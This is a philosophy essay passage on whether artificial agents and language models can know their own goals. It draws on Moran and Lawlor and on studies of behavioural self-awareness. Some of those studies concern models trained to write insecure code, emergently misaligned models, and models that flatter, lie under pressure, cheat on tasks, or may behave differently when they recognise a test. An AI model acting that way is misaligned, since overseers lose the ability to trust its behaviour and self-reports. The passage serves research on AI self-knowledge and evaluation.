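A defender of self-reading can object that the robot never needed most of the premises. On Fodor's view of desire, to want something is to have an inner symbol for it that plays the right causal role. The agent therefore needs to check only that U exists and that the planner chooses actions to raise it. A short planning horizon, misjudged positions and an odd prior affect whether the agent *gets* what it wants.

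When a man takes a quack's useless pills to get healthy, we say his goal is to be healthy, not to take useless pills. He can know that goal without knowing that the pills are useless. Likewise, the coin planner that reads "total coins over ten steps" could correctly report that its goal is to collect coins and that it is bad at collecting them.

The premise about reference may also be easier to satisfy than it looks. When the shutter robot tells itself "I want fewer blue cells", it can use the same symbol that appears in U. Whatever that symbol refers to, the robot's statement and its objective will be about the same thing. Tyler Burge made a similar point in 1988 about people's knowledge of their own thoughts. Reading the program can also distinguish the lever agent from its double, which watching their choices can't do.

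This argument works well for agents like KataGo with its search switched on, where a programmer wrote both the objective and the search that uses it. It is weaker for the coin planner whose two-step limit is a constant in the code, because that planner would pursue the ten-step total only if someone edited the code.

The shutter robot's knowledge is also fairly limited. It can truly say that it wants fewer blue cells, but not whether it would rather destroy the balls or cover its camera. To answer that, it would have to work out what its world model predicts, which the shorter argument was supposed to make unnecessary. The argument doesn't help the CoinRun runner at all, because the runner has no objective in the right role to read.

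### Code that the agent treats as authoritative

Another defence starts from the idea that knowing one's own mind doesn't always require discovering something. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), Richard Moran builds on an observation by Gareth Evans. If someone asks me whether I believe there will be a third world war, I answer by thinking about the state of the world and making up my mind, not by examining myself. Moran argues that I can speak with authority about my belief because what I believe is up to me, and that by stating the belief I commit myself to it.

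A commenter on *The Blue-Minimizing Robot* says their behaviour may look like that of a robot with a certain utility function. They argue that this resemblance is no reason to keep pursuing what the function rewards after deciding they don't want it.

An artificial agent could have a similar attitude to its code. Suppose it finds that its planner has been lowering U, and corrects the planner. The agent is treating U as a specification, in the sense that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy attributes to Raymond Turner. A specification has "correctness jurisdiction" over an artefact, which means that we revise the artefact if the two don't match. A model may contain the same information, but we would revise the model instead. For an agent that treats U as a specification, one bad choice wouldn't refute "my goal is U", because the agent counts the choice as a bug.

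Whether an agent would actually make the repair is another question. Three of the earlier agents would turn down the offer, assuming that their world models cover their own programs:

- The delivery robot with the reversed comparison predicts that the repair would lead to dry parcels and a high U. It picks the option with the lowest U, so it leaves the bug alone.
- Suppose the two-step coin planner can spend one step, without collecting a coin, to extend its horizon to ten. This would bring it 30 coins instead of 10. But over the next two steps it counts 1 coin with the repair and 2 without, so it declines.
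- The lever agent believes that with an ordinary prior it would pull the right-hand lever and probably lose all future reward. It keeps the prior it has.

Each agent uses the faulty part to judge the repair. To fix itself reliably, an agent would need a part the fault doesn't affect, such as a routine that compares each day's choices with the highest-scoring ones and rewrites the planner if they differ. A delivery robot with this routine would drive into the pond for one day at most. Over a longer period, its behaviour would be directed at high U, so U would also be its effective goal by the dispositional test.

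When the commitment works, the dispositional account and Moran's approach give the same answer. But an agent that says "I am committed to U" and keeps driving into the pond is making a promise it won't keep. Moran discusses this problem in humans using Sartre's gambler, who has resolved to stop and now stands in front of the gaming table. The gambler can treat his resolution as a decision that is up to him or as a psychological fact about a man who has broken many resolutions, and he would be foolish to ignore either view. Similarly, an agent with a repair routine can adopt U as its goal, but to know that it will pursue U, it also needs evidence that the routine works.

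The agent must also know which text has authority. In the first section, a function called "parcels delivered" actually counted doors opened. An agent that discovered this might rewrite the planner to open more doors, or rewrite the function to count parcels. In the second case, it would be treating the name as having authority over the code. Turner allows for this among human designers, who sometimes revise a specification because it failed to express what the clients wanted. So an agent can't tell just by reading the function whether it would defend that function.

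Commitment seems to fit beliefs and intentions better than desires. A person can make up her mind about what to do, but she often can't make herself want it, or stop wanting something else. Krista Lawlor argued in "Knowing What One Wants" (2009) that people often discover their desires by interpreting evidence about themselves. In her example, a woman wondering whether she wants another child notices that, while putting away her son's old clothes, she lingers over memories of holding a newborn. She also feels something like envy when an acquaintance is pregnant. She concludes that she does want another child.

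If this woman found an old diary entry in which she had written that she didn't want more children, she would weigh it against these feelings, and she might well trust the feelings more. Williamson's argument also suggests that she could have a desire without being in a position to know it, since he thinks having a desire is not a luminous condition. But desire may be a poor model for an agent with a written objective. The delivery robot's actions are computed from a written line, and nothing in the woman's head is known to play that role, so the line is much stronger evidence of the robot's goal than the diary entry is of hers. The human case is closer to that of agents whose tendencies come from training.

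### Language models that describe their own tendencies

A language model's tendencies are spread over billions of learned weights, so it can't look up its goal in a file. In 2025, Betley and colleagues reported in "Tell me about yourself" that models can sometimes describe these tendencies anyway. They trained models on examples that showed a behaviour without mentioning it, then asked the models about themselves.

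Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, repeated three of these settings on openly available models. In the first, they trained a model to prefer gambles, such as a 50% chance of a large reward, over a smaller guaranteed reward. In the second, the model learned to write code with security holes. In the third, it played a game in which it had to get its conversation partner to say a secret word without using the word or letting the partner guess it.

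The first model was then asked directly whether it preferred risk or safety, the second whether it wrote secure or insecure code, and the third which word it wanted the user to say. The table shows the proportion of answers that counted as self-aware. The small add-on makes the simplest possible adjustment to one layer of the network, and the large one adjusts all layers.

| Trained behaviour | Small add-on | Large add-on |
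|---|---|---|
| Risky choices | 100% | 100% |
| Insecure code | 85% | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | 66% | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | 56% | 68% |

Bozoukov and colleagues reproduced most of the effect without the add-on by adding a single fixed vector to the model's internal activity. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code had almost nothing in common, and using one in place of the other produced self-aware answers only 10% to 22% of the time. Bozoukov and colleagues suggest that the models may be adopting separate "self-aware personas" rather than developing a unified self-awareness.

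The vector also suggests a simpler explanation. If something in the network pushes the model towards risk in general, it may affect both the model's choices between gambles and the word it gives when asked what it prefers. The model wouldn't have to inspect itself to answer. Its answer might still be safe, because the answer would change whenever the tendency did. The delivery robot's answer would be less safe in this respect, because the robot reads the same U however its planner works.

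Some later results are consistent with this. *Emergently Misaligned Language Models Show Behavioral Self-Awareness That Shifts With Subsequent Realignment* (2026) studied models that had become broadly harmful after narrow training. These models described themselves as more harmful than before, and their descriptions shifted back after further training to undo the harm. The effect was clear in models trained on trivia questions but weaker and less consistent in those trained on code.

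In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) trained models to predict properties of their own answers to hypothetical questions. Each model predicted these properties better than a different model trained on the same data. When the researchers changed a model's behaviour, its predictions about itself also changed.

The largest test of untrained self-description gave mostly negative results. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) studied twelve models, some of them with and without step-by-step reasoning, on nine evaluations of behaviour such as flattery, lying under pressure and cheating on a task. They measured how often each model did these things in different conditions, then asked it to predict the rates. In one evaluation, they measured how often a model in each school subject gave up a correct answer when the user objected. The table shows the correlation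 between several kinds of prediction and a model's behaviour, where 1 is a perfect correlation and 0 is none.

| Basis for the prediction | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The model's answer about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The same, with its own record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| The same as the first, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| Its answer about AI agents in general, with the exact questions | 0.28 |
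| Other models' answers about *themselves*, with the exact questions | 0.35 |
| The average measured behaviour of other models | 0.53 |

If the models had special knowledge of themselves, their answers should have matched their own behaviour much better than that of other models, but the correlations were 0.27 for their own behaviour and 0.25 for that of other models. Blandfort and Pawar detected no advantage for larger models. The only clear effect of asking about "you" rather than AI agents in general was to lower the predicted rates of harmful behaviour. They conclude that a model's description of itself is mostly a theory of how AI assistants behave, with a favourable bias.

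These results don't contradict those of Bozoukov and colleagues. A model trained hard in one direction may be able to report that direction even if an ordinary model can't report which school subjects it gives in on most often. The second task is also harder for an outsider. Blandfort and Pawar acknowledge that some models may have recognized the evaluations and behaved differently in them, which would make even an accurate self-description look wrong.

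They also tried to train self-knowledge into four models by showing them records of their own behaviour. The models got better at predicting the kind of behaviour they were trained on, but the training also changed that behaviour, so their predictions partly described how they behaved before it. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) reports a more encouraging result for explanations of individual answers. Models trained on fixed explanations explained their own current behaviour better than they explained the original model's. A replication found the same result in all four additional models.

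Blandfort and Pawar suggest that the difference arises because a model has to represent something about a single answer to produce it, so training can connect that representation to what the model says about itself. In contrast, they suggest, no single run of the network represents a rate across many situations. A goal is more like the rate, since it shows only in what an agent would do across many situations.
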